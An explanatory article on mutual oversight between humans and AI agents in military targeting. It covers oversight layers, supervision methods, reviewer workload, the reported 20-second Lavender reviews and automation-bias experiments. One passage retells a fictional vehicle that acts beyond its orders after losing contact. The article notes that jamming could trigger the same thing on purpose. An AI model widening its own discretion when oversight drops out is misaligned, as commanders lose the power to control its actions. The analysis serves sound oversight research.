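# Mutual oversight between humans and AI agents in military decision-making

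## What does it mean for humans and AI agents to oversee each other?

Mutual oversight means that humans and AI agents each monitor and guide what the other does, and can intervene in it. An AI agent here is software that pursues a task with some independence, whether it recommends, plans or acts. Armed forces use such agents to find targets, prepare plans and shoot down drones, and the debate about them has mostly concerned how much control a person should keep over the machine. Under mutual oversight, software would also monitor the people, warn them of a likely mistake and perhaps delay an order. Proponents want these checks in layers, so that if one operator misses an error, a staff cell, a command or an institution with the power to change the decision can still catch it.

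Human supervision of weapons is established policy, but machine supervision of the people who choose targets is still mostly a proposal. The idea draws on older research on how good human teams work.

### Three kinds of AI agent

A decision-support system informs or recommends but does not itself use force. Ukraine's Avengers platform, for example, analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. People then validate the targets and decide where to use scarce munitions. That maximum averages more than one candidate target a minute, day and night. At that rate, exhausted analysts may approve targets they can no longer examine. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

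A supervised weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without waiting for a person to approve each interception. The Cipher Brief piece argues that when dozens of drones arrive at once, approving every shot can be so slow that more people die than if the system fired under rules that people set beforehand.

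Other agents work as teammates, with their own role that other members depend on. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes an experiment in which software served as one of three crew members controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software communicated well enough in a restricted form of natural language, but it failed at coordination. It did not anticipate what its human crewmates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The humans gradually adopted the software's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

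Companies now promise far more capable teammates. Scale AI, an American AI firm, describes "agentic warfare", in which agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders at every level. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that it is unclear where such an agent would fall among the Pentagon's categories of autonomy, because those categories describe weapons.

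### The targeting process and the "loop"

Most of the argument about military AI concerns targeting, the process of selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a response to them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest edition of US targeting doctrine open to the public, divides the process into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance, including priorities and who may validate targets or approve the target list.
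2. Staff develop targets. They begin with an enemy system, such as air defence or fuel supply, work down to individual sites, check these against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and rank them.
3. Analysts compare the available weapons and other means with the parts of each target that matter most.
4. The commander decides, and the staff assign forces.
5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
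6. Staff assess what the strike achieved, and the result feeds the next round.

The phases can overlap. Before a lawful attack, someone must also make a proportionality assessment, the legal weighing of expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage.

How much checking is possible depends a good deal on time. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance, while dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. For dynamic targets, crews follow a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, and engage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of intelligence for both, but concede that a dynamic target may be studied in less detail before the strike. A two-hour review fits deliberate targeting but may be too slow to be useful in dynamic targeting.

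Militaries already use software in much of the targeting process. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and even automate their targeting workflows, and that Israeli forces "bank" targets before a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track thousands of them.

The usual terms for human control, however, mainly describe the moment when force is used. With a human in the loop, a person must authorise each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without human authorisation, supervision or intervention. The first category roughly matches what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and the second its operator-supervised ones. Russia's V2U, a drone that loiters before it strikes, would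 belong to the third if Ukrainian intelligence has described it correctly.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how people use a system more than the system itself. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can run an entire mission cycle alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security rightly concludes that autonomy depends partly on a choice to let the system act. Armed forces can change that choice without changing the drone. In an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, the Pentagon envisions moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and NDTV published their account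 in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The terms "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" all describe a machine that acts, and they differ only in the person's role. None of them covers a machine that monitors the person.

### How people already check people

Armed forces already place checks on individual humans who make grave decisions. The oldest of these checks is the chain of command. In US doctrine, only the joint force commander, who leads a force drawn from several services, may validate a time-sensitive target, one so dangerous or fleeting that it needs an immediate response. Some targets must be referred to a higher authority because the likely harm to civilians or the political consequences exceed thresholds set at the national level. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the whole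 process as a command function that belongs to no single specialty, and calls for strategists, operators, intelligence staff and lawyers to take part.

Judge advocates are the lawyers who advise the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander who hears that an action would be unlawful has strong reasons to stop, but the decision stays with the commander.

Under the US two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical components. Each must know enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. Either can prevent an act by refusing to take part, regardless of rank and without having to persuade the other. The rule covers the people who handle the weapons and carry out a launch order, but not the decision to launch, which the president makes alone.

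### One-way and mutual oversight

Such human checks work by monitoring, guiding and intervening, and the same terms apply to machines. Monitoring means tracking what the other party is doing and comparing it with what should be happening. Guiding means influencing the other party's next step without changing who decides, for instance through an instruction, advice or an estimate of uncertainty. Intervening means changing what the other party does, through anything from a warning to a veto or a takeover. There is no sharp line between guidance and mild intervention.

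In one-way oversight, the human does all the monitoring and correcting. Engineers have long called this supervisory control. The person sets the goals, checks whether operations are proceeding normally, works out what has gone wrong and intervenes. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee adopted as a reference point, held that a person has meaningful control only with freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. A stop button alone does not meet these conditions, and an operator with one second to press it lacks at least the necessary time.

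AI agents can also oversee humans. For example, a planner might nominate a building as a weapons store, and software might compare the coordinates with a public map and find a clinic there. The software would show the planner the mismatch and how recent the map is, then hold the nomination back until a second officer had looked at it. It would thus have monitored, guided and intervened. The check and the warning are modest steps and probably feasible. Some targeting experts already hope for an automated check against sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for human review, NDTV reports. The hold is harder to classify. Software that can delay a target but never choose one does not fit well into the distinction US commanders draw between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it, as in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant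 to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

The NATO conditions also help in assessing the machine. It usually has enough time, and it has whatever power to affect events people have given it. Its understanding is the weak point. The planner may have a report from that morning that the clinic has moved, and software without access to the report would keep raising the same mistaken objection.

### Where the idea comes from

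In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (October 2025), Clara Maathuis and Kasper Cools proposed a model in which a human and an AI agent learn from each other during an operation. The model includes "multi-layer oversight", which lets both parties "monitor, guide, and intervene in each other's actions at various levels".

Three other practices accompany mutual oversight. Under adjustable autonomy, the AI agent's delegated authority, meaning how much it may do without asking first, rises or falls during the task. Each party also explains its reasoning to the other, and joint decisions take account of how confident each party is. These practices are meant to improve trust calibration, the match between a person's reliance on a system and the system's actual reliability, and shared situation awareness, how far team members share the same correct picture of events.

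Maathuis and Cools expect multi-layer oversight to promote transparency, accountability and operational safety. They assert this more than they argue for it, but there is a plausible argument for each benefit. Neither party can usefully correct reasoning that it cannot see, so mutual checking creates a need for explanations. If the system records warnings and responses, an investigator can later find out who knew what. A second check may also catch an error that the first one missed, but extra layers help only when they fail independently. If the operator, the software and the reviewing officer all rely on the same outdated database, they will all be wrong together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

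The paper's formal model falls short of the mutual oversight it promises, and the paper does not name the "various levels". In the model's oversight loop, the human oversees the AI agent. As the agent gains authority, the human conducts more reviews and the agent owes more explanations. The nearest thing to a check on the human is a safety loop that reduces the agent's authority and the flow of tasks when the person's workload gets too high. This loop responds to the person's condition but includes no way to dispute their judgement. The accompanying simulation of one hypothetical strike therefore does not test mutual oversight in the full sense.

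The better-developed half of the idea of mutual oversight comes from psychology. *Is there a “Big Five” in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) reviews two decades of research on human teams and identifies five core components of teamwork, of which mutual performance monitoring and backup behaviour are the most relevant here. Mutual performance monitoring is the ability to "keep track of fellow team members' work while carrying out their own", to catch slips before or soon after they happen. Backup behaviour means noticing that a teammate is failing or overloaded, then coaching the teammate, helping with the task or finishing it. In a 1968 experiment cited in the paper, teams whose members could compensate for each other under high stress made fewer errors.

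Salas and colleagues proposed that monitoring improves results through the backup it leads to, so monitoring that never leads to backup would be worth little. For monitoring to work, they proposed, team members need a shared mental model, meaning a common understanding of the task and of who should be doing what. Without one, they cannot tell a mistake from a sensible departure from the plan. They also need trust, or monitoring will look like colleagues keeping tabs on one another. These were propositions for further research, and Salas and colleagues warned that they would be hard to test, because an attentive teammate looks the same as an inattentive one when nobody makes a mistake.

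In 2022, the National Academies committee applied this research to teams of humans and AI, and named mutual support and backup among the benefits of treating an AI system as a teammate. Backup requires some overlap in roles, because a member who knows nothing of another's job cannot take it over. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments, also lists backup behaviour among the key factors in human-AI teams.

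The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a "teammate" because he thinks the word will mislead users about what the software can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools" that keep the human plainly in control. The committee replied that soldiers have long worked with animals, so a team member need not be human. This is a fair answer about membership but a weaker one about oversight, since animals are not expected to review their handlers' decisions. The committee judged the AI systems of the time well short of good teammates, but that judgement is dated because it predates the AI models now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The committee was also unsure whether models of human or human-animal teams suit human-AI teams at all, and better AI does not by itself settle that question.

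The committee was firm that being on a team does not make the members equal and that the human should be in charge, partly because people function better when they are engaged and partly because they are legally and morally accountable for what they do. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's 2026 doctrine likewise holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. A commander who dismisses a sound warning may face an inquiry or a court martial. Software can check a commander's decision, but it cannot be held responsible if its false alarm stops a strike that would have saved a platoon. Someone who built it, approved it or gave it the power to interfere has to answer instead, and where no person fairly can, there is a responsibility gap.

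## At which levels does this oversight take place?

Maathuis and Cools refer to "various levels" of oversight without naming them, but other researchers have tried to define them. A level must have the power to change a decision as well as check it, so an auditor who can read the logs of a strike but can't change anything, during the strike or later, doesn't qualify. Some researchers divide the levels by how quickly people can respond, others by institution and phase of an operation. Two military models from 2026 move much of the control to before an AI agent starts work.

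### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) presents the most general scheme, which begins with two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and contains the people who watch that work, with their own tools and rules. One person can fill roles in both layers. For example, an intelligence analyst who uses targeting software and rejects one of its proposals is both doing the task and overseeing it.

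Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three layers of its own:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The overseer can halt, modify or override one before it does harm.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. Engineers may retrain the software, and managers may change the users' training or the way they divide the work.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws, regulations and contracts. A compliance officer can demand evidence and order corrections.

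People in each layer go through the same loop. They monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then watch the effects. To monitor well, they must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They can intervene only if they have the authority and skill to act and an action is still feasible.

Air traffic control is the closest to military command of the four cases that Gaube and colleagues examine. Software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of collisions and recommends new flight paths. Controllers accept, modify or override the recommendations. Supervisors watch several sectors of airspace and can split or merge sectors when a controller has too much or too little to do. Controllers and supervisors can each switch off a malfunctioning system. Engineers and experienced controllers study error patterns, typically in weekly or monthly reviews, and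 after incidents. Compliance staff can suspend a system or a person.

Escalation connects these layers. A controller who sees a risk but cannot deal with it can flag it to a supervisor or on-call engineers, or log it for later study. Information also travels down, as when a regulator issues a new rule. A flag's usefulness depends on how quickly its recipient can act. Suppose an analyst notices half an hour before a strike that the software confuses buses with military trucks. A supervisor can still stop the strike, but engineers can protect only later ones because a fix takes time to test. In air traffic control, for example, a software change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it. Someone in the real-time layer therefore needs the power to pause the action while people in slower layers examine the problem.

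Someone also has to be responsible for each flagged problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They tested this case and three others only on paper. The exercise suggests that the scheme helps people find gaps in an oversight arrangement, but it didn't measure whether the scheme reduces accidents.

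The scheme is only partly mutual because people come under oversight only from other people. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity that technology may support. In their air traffic example, a dashboard shows each controller's workload, and a human supervisor acts on it. An AI agent that noticed a controller's mistake could alert a human overseer but could not take on that role itself.

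### Before, during and after the use of a weapon

In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020) divide oversight into three layers. The technical layer covers the weapon itself, including its inputs and outputs. The socio-technical layer covers the people who operate the weapon, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise those people. They divide each layer into the periods before, during and after the weapon is used, and looked for a Dutch military instrument for each of the nine combinations.

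Before a mission, the UN or NATO issues a mandate, commanders receive rules of engagement, and a weapon control status sets how freely a weapon may fire. During the mission, the targeting process governs the choice of targets, a forward air controller can control the release of a weapon, and some guided missiles correct their own course. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, the unit files a report that goes through the military police to the public prosecutor, and the government informs parliament.

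All nine boxes are filled, but Verdiesen and colleagues found two gaps in the "during" column once the weapon is autonomous. First, a fully autonomous weapon chooses its own means to reach its goal after launch, so nobody has the ongoing control over its actions that a forward air controller has over an ordinary bomb release. Second, at the governance level, the armed forces run the targeting process themselves, and no independent institution monitors the weapon while it is in use. Verdiesen and colleagues list an outside monitoring process as one possible remedy and leave its design to later work. An outside body could perhaps monitor running figures, such as how often operators reject the software's proposals, and demand a pause when these look wrong. It could hardly approve individual strikes against targets that appear for only a few minutes.

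Reviews of past missions often fail to influence the next mandate, partly because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while each country conducts its own review. The armed forces can apply lessons about a weapon more easily at the lower levels, where they control both the report and the rules.

The framework by Verdiesen and colleagues is outdated in one respect. It treats the targeting process as a human check on the weapon, but US and Israeli forces now use software in that process, so part of the check needs oversight too.

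AI agents also make "before" and "during" harder to separate. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken. One assumption is that the system in the field is still the one the testers examined. But an agent that accumulates memory may behave differently after a few weeks, even though nobody has declared a change. Another problem appears only when several agents work together, because their plans may conflict even if each is valid on its own.

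Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field such a system has to be ongoing. Test evidence should have an expiry condition, and a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This would give the institution a role during an operation, when Verdiesen and colleagues found it absent. Richard and colleagues also warn that agents make supervision harder, because when agents delegate to other agents, the operator has more to supervise and less time to intervene. They did not assess how to test for this, because such tests require experiments with human operators.

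### Control through orders and constraints

Both military models of 2026 respond to dissatisfaction with oversight in which a human watches and approves. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University describe five levels of autonomy. At the highest level, no people are involved at the moment of action, and control depends on testing before deployment and on limits in doctrine. They propose Synthesized Command and Control, which combines mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds with decision logs that others can audit.

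The pair took the idea further the next month in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that by the time an AI agent asks a person to approve a strike, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person with few real options. But if people had to approve every earlier step, the software would lose the speed that made it attractive. They therefore propose translating the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into constraints and weightings inside the software, so that human choices limit every automated step.

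The article represents an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as policy limits, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), converts this spectrum into the governed behaviour, S(f), much as an equaliser turns down the treble in a recording and leaves the bass alone. The article offers no method for measuring the frequency of an order or for choosing the weights. Its text also uses S(f) for the system's actual behaviour, while its diagram caption uses it for supervisory constraints. For now, the spectrum is best read as a metaphor, and the article's stronger point, about late approval, doesn't depend on it.

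*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on mission command, which many Western armed forces profess to follow. Under this approach, the commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to subordinates. The paper proposes extending this to machines, which would act within limits that testers have certified and report when set conditions arise. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command among soldiers, doesn't apply, because a machine cannot trust its commander. They replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine, gained through training with it and evidence of its reliability.

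They illustrate the model with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the middle one for speed and concealment. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time, and informs the commander. Later a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

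Hepworth and colleagues use such situations to argue against permanent observation. If an operator must see everything and be able to intervene at once, the machine needs a constant, fast connection, which an enemy can jam or otherwise exploit. A machine that can work from orders alone keeps operating when the connection fails.

This is a good argument against making safety depend on a radio link, but the vehicle in the story gave itself more freedom once it lost contact, and an enemy with a jammer could cause this deliberately. If a medical vehicle stops and waits for a reply, its patient may die, whereas a strike agent that stops will often lose only an opportunity, though it may sometimes leave friendly troops exposed. The commander's order in the story required a report but did not say whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply, which an order to a strike agent would have to specify.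 Because the story's writers chose its ending, it cannot show how often such discretion would go wrong.

### How the models compare

| Model | Who acts | On what information | How fast | Power to stop an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Operators, supervisors, engineers and compliance officers | Single outputs, error patterns, audits | Immediately to months later | Real-time overseers can override or halt; other layers can suspend or change the system |
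| Verdiesen and colleagues | Operators, commanders and political institutions | Mandates, rules of engagement, damage and mission reports | Mostly before and after use | Strong before launch, but none over a fully autonomous weapon afterwards |
| Annett and Giordano | Commanders and designers, then the software | Intent and rules in the form of constraints | At machine speed, except at checkpoints | Constraints limit the software; people can intervene at checkpoints |
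| Hepworth and colleagues | The commander, then the machine | Orders, the machine's confirmation of them, and its reports | Before the mission and when a reporting condition arises | Limits set in advance; the commander can step in while the link works |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful standard for judging these arrangements. It holds that overseers are effective only if they have the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive and carry out a decision. An overseer whose stop button does nothing lacks the power to make a difference, and one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks self-control.

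Real-time overseers have the most power over a particular strike, but they may be too rushed or bored to pay close attention. An institution can study hundreds of strikes without hurry, but it usually has no power over the one under way. A commander who sets limits in advance can think about them calmly but may know little about what the machine encounters once contact is lost. None of these positions reliably meets all four conditions, which is a reason to combine them.

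The standard is harder to apply to an AI agent that oversees people. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and software cannot be held responsible.

### A strike-planning cell, layer by layer

For example, in the strike that Maathuis and Cools simulated, a joint force plans a cyberattack to shut down the command servers of an air-defence network in a coastal city for 60 minutes so that aircraft can get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. One operator and one AI agent have an hour to assess proportionality.

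A real headquarters would involve more people. Suppose the operator has the first 30 minutes, the staff and legal adviser the next 20, and the commander the last 10. The table shows what each could check. The entries on what the agent could check mostly illustrate what mutual oversight would require.

| Layer | What humans can check in the AI agent | What the agent could check in the humans | Time available |
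|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether its map of affected networks includes the hospital links; whether its stated confidence fits the evidence | Whether the operator is overloaded or has accepted an estimate without opening the evidence | About 30 minutes |
| Staff and legal adviser | Whether its sources are current; whether it has overlooked a less harmful option | Whether the legal advice covers the latest version of the plan; whether staff have dropped a known civilian site from it | About 20 minutes |
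| Commander | Whether its options fit the commander's intent; whether it has narrowed the choice too early | Whether the order contradicts earlier limits or ignores an open objection | About 10 minutes |
| Institution | Test results, error patterns and changes since approval | Whether units habitually approve in seconds or dismiss warnings across many operations | Weeks or months before and after; usually none during the hour |

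The published frameworks describe many ways for humans to check the agent, but at most levels they describe none for the agent to check the humans. At the operator level, the safety loop of Maathuis and Cools and the air traffic dashboards of Gaube and colleagues cover the operator's excessive workload but not the operator's mistakes.

The cell for the staff and legal adviser is empty. This is odd, because some of the checks that belong there are simple. If the lawyer reviewed the third version of a plan and the commander is about to approve the fifth, software can detect the mismatch and prompt the lawyer to look again, without having to assess whether the strike is lawful.

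At the commander's level, the vehicle in the story by Hepworth and colleagues provides a limited check by repeating the mission and its main constraints back to the commander, as a soldier would. This can expose an order that the machine has misunderstood, but it gives the machine no procedure for objecting to an order that it has understood correctly and that rests on a mistake. Hepworth and colleagues say that robots should be able to communicate "counterplans", but they don't say what happens if the commander rejects one.

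At the institutional level, the closest published idea is in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which treats the quality of human oversight as something researchers can measure by monitoring behaviour. A command could record how long reviewers spend on each proposal and how often they change one. These figures would need careful interpretation, because a reviewer who rarely objects may be inattentive or may have good software. The time column also has a gap, because the institution has no part in the decisive hour. Verdiesen and colleagues found the same gap at the governance level.

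The time limit also affects escalation within the cell. If the operator discovers the hospital link after 25 minutes, the staff can look for another way into the network and the lawyer can reconsider the expected harm. If the operator discovers it after 55 minutes, the commander has five minutes left and no time to consult anyone properly. Because the latest warnings may be the most important, the cell could set a cut-off in advance, after which any serious new objection automatically postpones the strike.

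## How do people supervise an AI agent, and how often do they catch its errors?

People can supervise an AI agent by setting limits before it starts, approving each action, vetoing an action within a time window, calling off an action that has begun, or reviewing the results. These methods require different knowledge and fail in different ways when the communications link goes down. It is hard to say how often supervisors catch errors because few figures from real operations are public. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, where many people followed bad advice from a machine, though military cadets did so less often than civilians.

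### Ways to intervene, from launch to review

A commander can limit where an agent acts, for how long, against what type of target and with how much delegated authority. For example, a commander might allow a drone to search a two-kilometre square for 20 minutes and attack only armoured vehicles. To set these limits well, the commander must know what else is in the square, how soon that could change and how often the software mistakes a bus for a tank. The preparation may take hours or days, but it adds no delay during the engagement. The limits also work without a communications link if the drone stores them on board.

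But limits set before launch reflect only what people knew and wanted at the time. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent it to that station, according to Ukrainian officials and experts cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Near the end of the flight it selected a target by itself, using software that reportedly recognised propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. The title of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, fits only the end of the flight, since people had chosen the place and the type of target. The drone apparently had no antennas for remote control, so nobody could correct it after launch. The limits did nothing to protect civilians, because the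 operators had chosen a petrol station in a city.

If a person must approve each action, the agent waits. The supervisor needs to know what the target is, how the agent identified it, who is nearby and what has changed since the last image. The review can take from seconds to hours. If the communication link fails, a properly designed agent does nothing. This prevents a wrongful strike, but if the agent controls an interceptor, it also lets the incoming drone through.

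Under a veto rule, the agent announces an action and carries it out unless someone objects within a set time, such as ten seconds. The supervisor needs the same information as under an approval rule but has less time to get it. If the supervisor is distracted, the action goes ahead, whereas an approval rule would have blocked it. The action also goes ahead if the communications link fails, because no objection can reach the agent, so designers would have to make the agent stop unless it keeps receiving a signal that someone is watching.

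To call off an action already under way, a supervisor must notice that something is wrong and know how late the action can still be stopped. The supervisor may have half an hour to recall an aircraft on a long approach but no time to stop a missile in its final dive. During the war with Iran in 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered, according to CNN reporting recounted by Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. The case shows the value of actions slow enough to stop, but it is weak evidence that recalls are reliable, because CNN's account does not explain how the error was discovered.

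A recall order needs a working link, unless the agent already has instructions to turn back when it loses contact. Planning for poor communications is also difficult when several agents have to coordinate. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, a research agenda for the US Army, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) point out that existing methods mostly assume simple restrictions, such as a fixed delay or a maximum distance between agents. Battlefield jamming disrupts communications less predictably than these methods assume.

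Reviewing a strike afterwards can take days or months and requires records of what the agent reported, what the people did and what the weapon hit. A lost link matters less if a recorder survives, but a one-way attack drone destroys its own recorder, along with any data it has not transmitted. Review comes too late to help the people affected by that strike, but it is the only method that could show how often the earlier methods of supervision work. At a US congressional hearing in September 2026, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Military Times reports that an inspector general had found in May that the Pentagon's programme on civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended.

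### What effective supervision requires

The NATO working group's conditions for meaningful control, such as enough time, understanding and power to affect the system, apply to all of these methods. Strength in one condition rarely makes up for weakness in another. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 wrong recommendations, and reviewers have time to open the evidence for 60 of them. That evidence contains signs of the error in 40 cases. The reviewers recognise the error in 30 of those, and are willing and able to reject the recommendation in 24. A stronger veto would help little, because it could stop at most six more errors, while 40 got through because nobody had time to look at the evidence.

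The quality of the software also affects how many errors get past a review. The Pentagon's Maven system correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the current version performs.

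In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 identifications, 600 of them right, and reviewers judge each one independently with 84% accuracy. They approve 504 right identifications and 64 wrong ones, so about 11% of what they approve is wrong. If fog reduces the number of right identifications to 300, the reviewers approve 252 right ones and 112 wrong ones. The share of approvals that are wrong rises to about 31% because the software makes more errors, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

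Real reviewers would probably do worse than this in both cases, because fog hampers people too and most reviewers see the software's answer before they form their own.

### How many recommendations can people check?

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day and that each takes 30 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 500 person-hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Covering days off or having a colleague check each review would require more people.

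| Time for each review | Person-hours for 1,000 reviews | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 3 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |

Some real systems work at this scale. Ukraine's Avengers platform reportedly makes up to 12,000 identifications a week. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 6,000 person-hours a week, or about 36 desks staffed day and night. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Planners can study fixed sites months in advance, so each target may have received more than a few minutes of attention. But any last check for recent changes had to cover a very large number of targets at once.

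Armed forces are using AI to reduce the number of people involved in targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts supply 240 person-hours a day. If they spent all of that time reviewing 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time.

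A headquarters can make better use of its reviewers' time by first sorting the recommendations by difficulty. If 900 of the 1,000 are simple enough to review in five minutes each and the other 100 get two hours each, the total falls to 275 person-hours and the hard cases get four times as much attention as before. But the sorting then becomes a safety decision, because an apartment block that the software has mislabelled as an isolated depot will get only a five-minute review.

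### The reported review times for Lavender

Israel's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how the army had used it early in the war. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

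At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 recommendations in less than six hours. A half-hour review takes 90 times as long. +972 reported that the system was wrong in as many as 10% of cases, which would mean up to 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations. What the officer checks may matter more than how long the check takes. Checking only the target's sex would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas, however long the officer spent.

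The officers seem to have become less careful over time. One source, quoted in Common Dreams, recalled that they checked the machine for errors at first but at some point came to rely on it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that they did so even though they knew it misidentified people.

The Israeli army disputes this account. In a response quoted in The Conversation, it said that analysts must independently examine targets to verify that they meet the relevant legal definitions. The same article mentions an Israeli intelligence official who told another outlet that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Kahn and colleagues, however, judge that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They say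 this in a footnote that relies on a later Washington Post investigation.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the opposing accounts at least partly compatible, which seems right, since the army described what analysts were obliged to do and the officers described what happened in practice. The explanation about commanders' confidence levels doesn't establish how long reviewers spent on each name. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level gets a longer list with more errors, but makes that decision before any review begins. The 20-second figure comes from a few anonymous officers, so it is good evidence that some reviews were this short but poor evidence about the average.

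### What experiments have found

The largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an adviser, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an algorithm, and had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. Its advice was randomly right or wrong.

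People who were least familiar with AI changed their answers on an algorithm's advice 19% of the time. The rate rose to 29% among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

These figures measure how often people changed their answer, whether or not the advice was right, so they don't measure how often people missed errors. The participants could also barely tell the aircraft apart. They averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had a decent reason to listen to an adviser.

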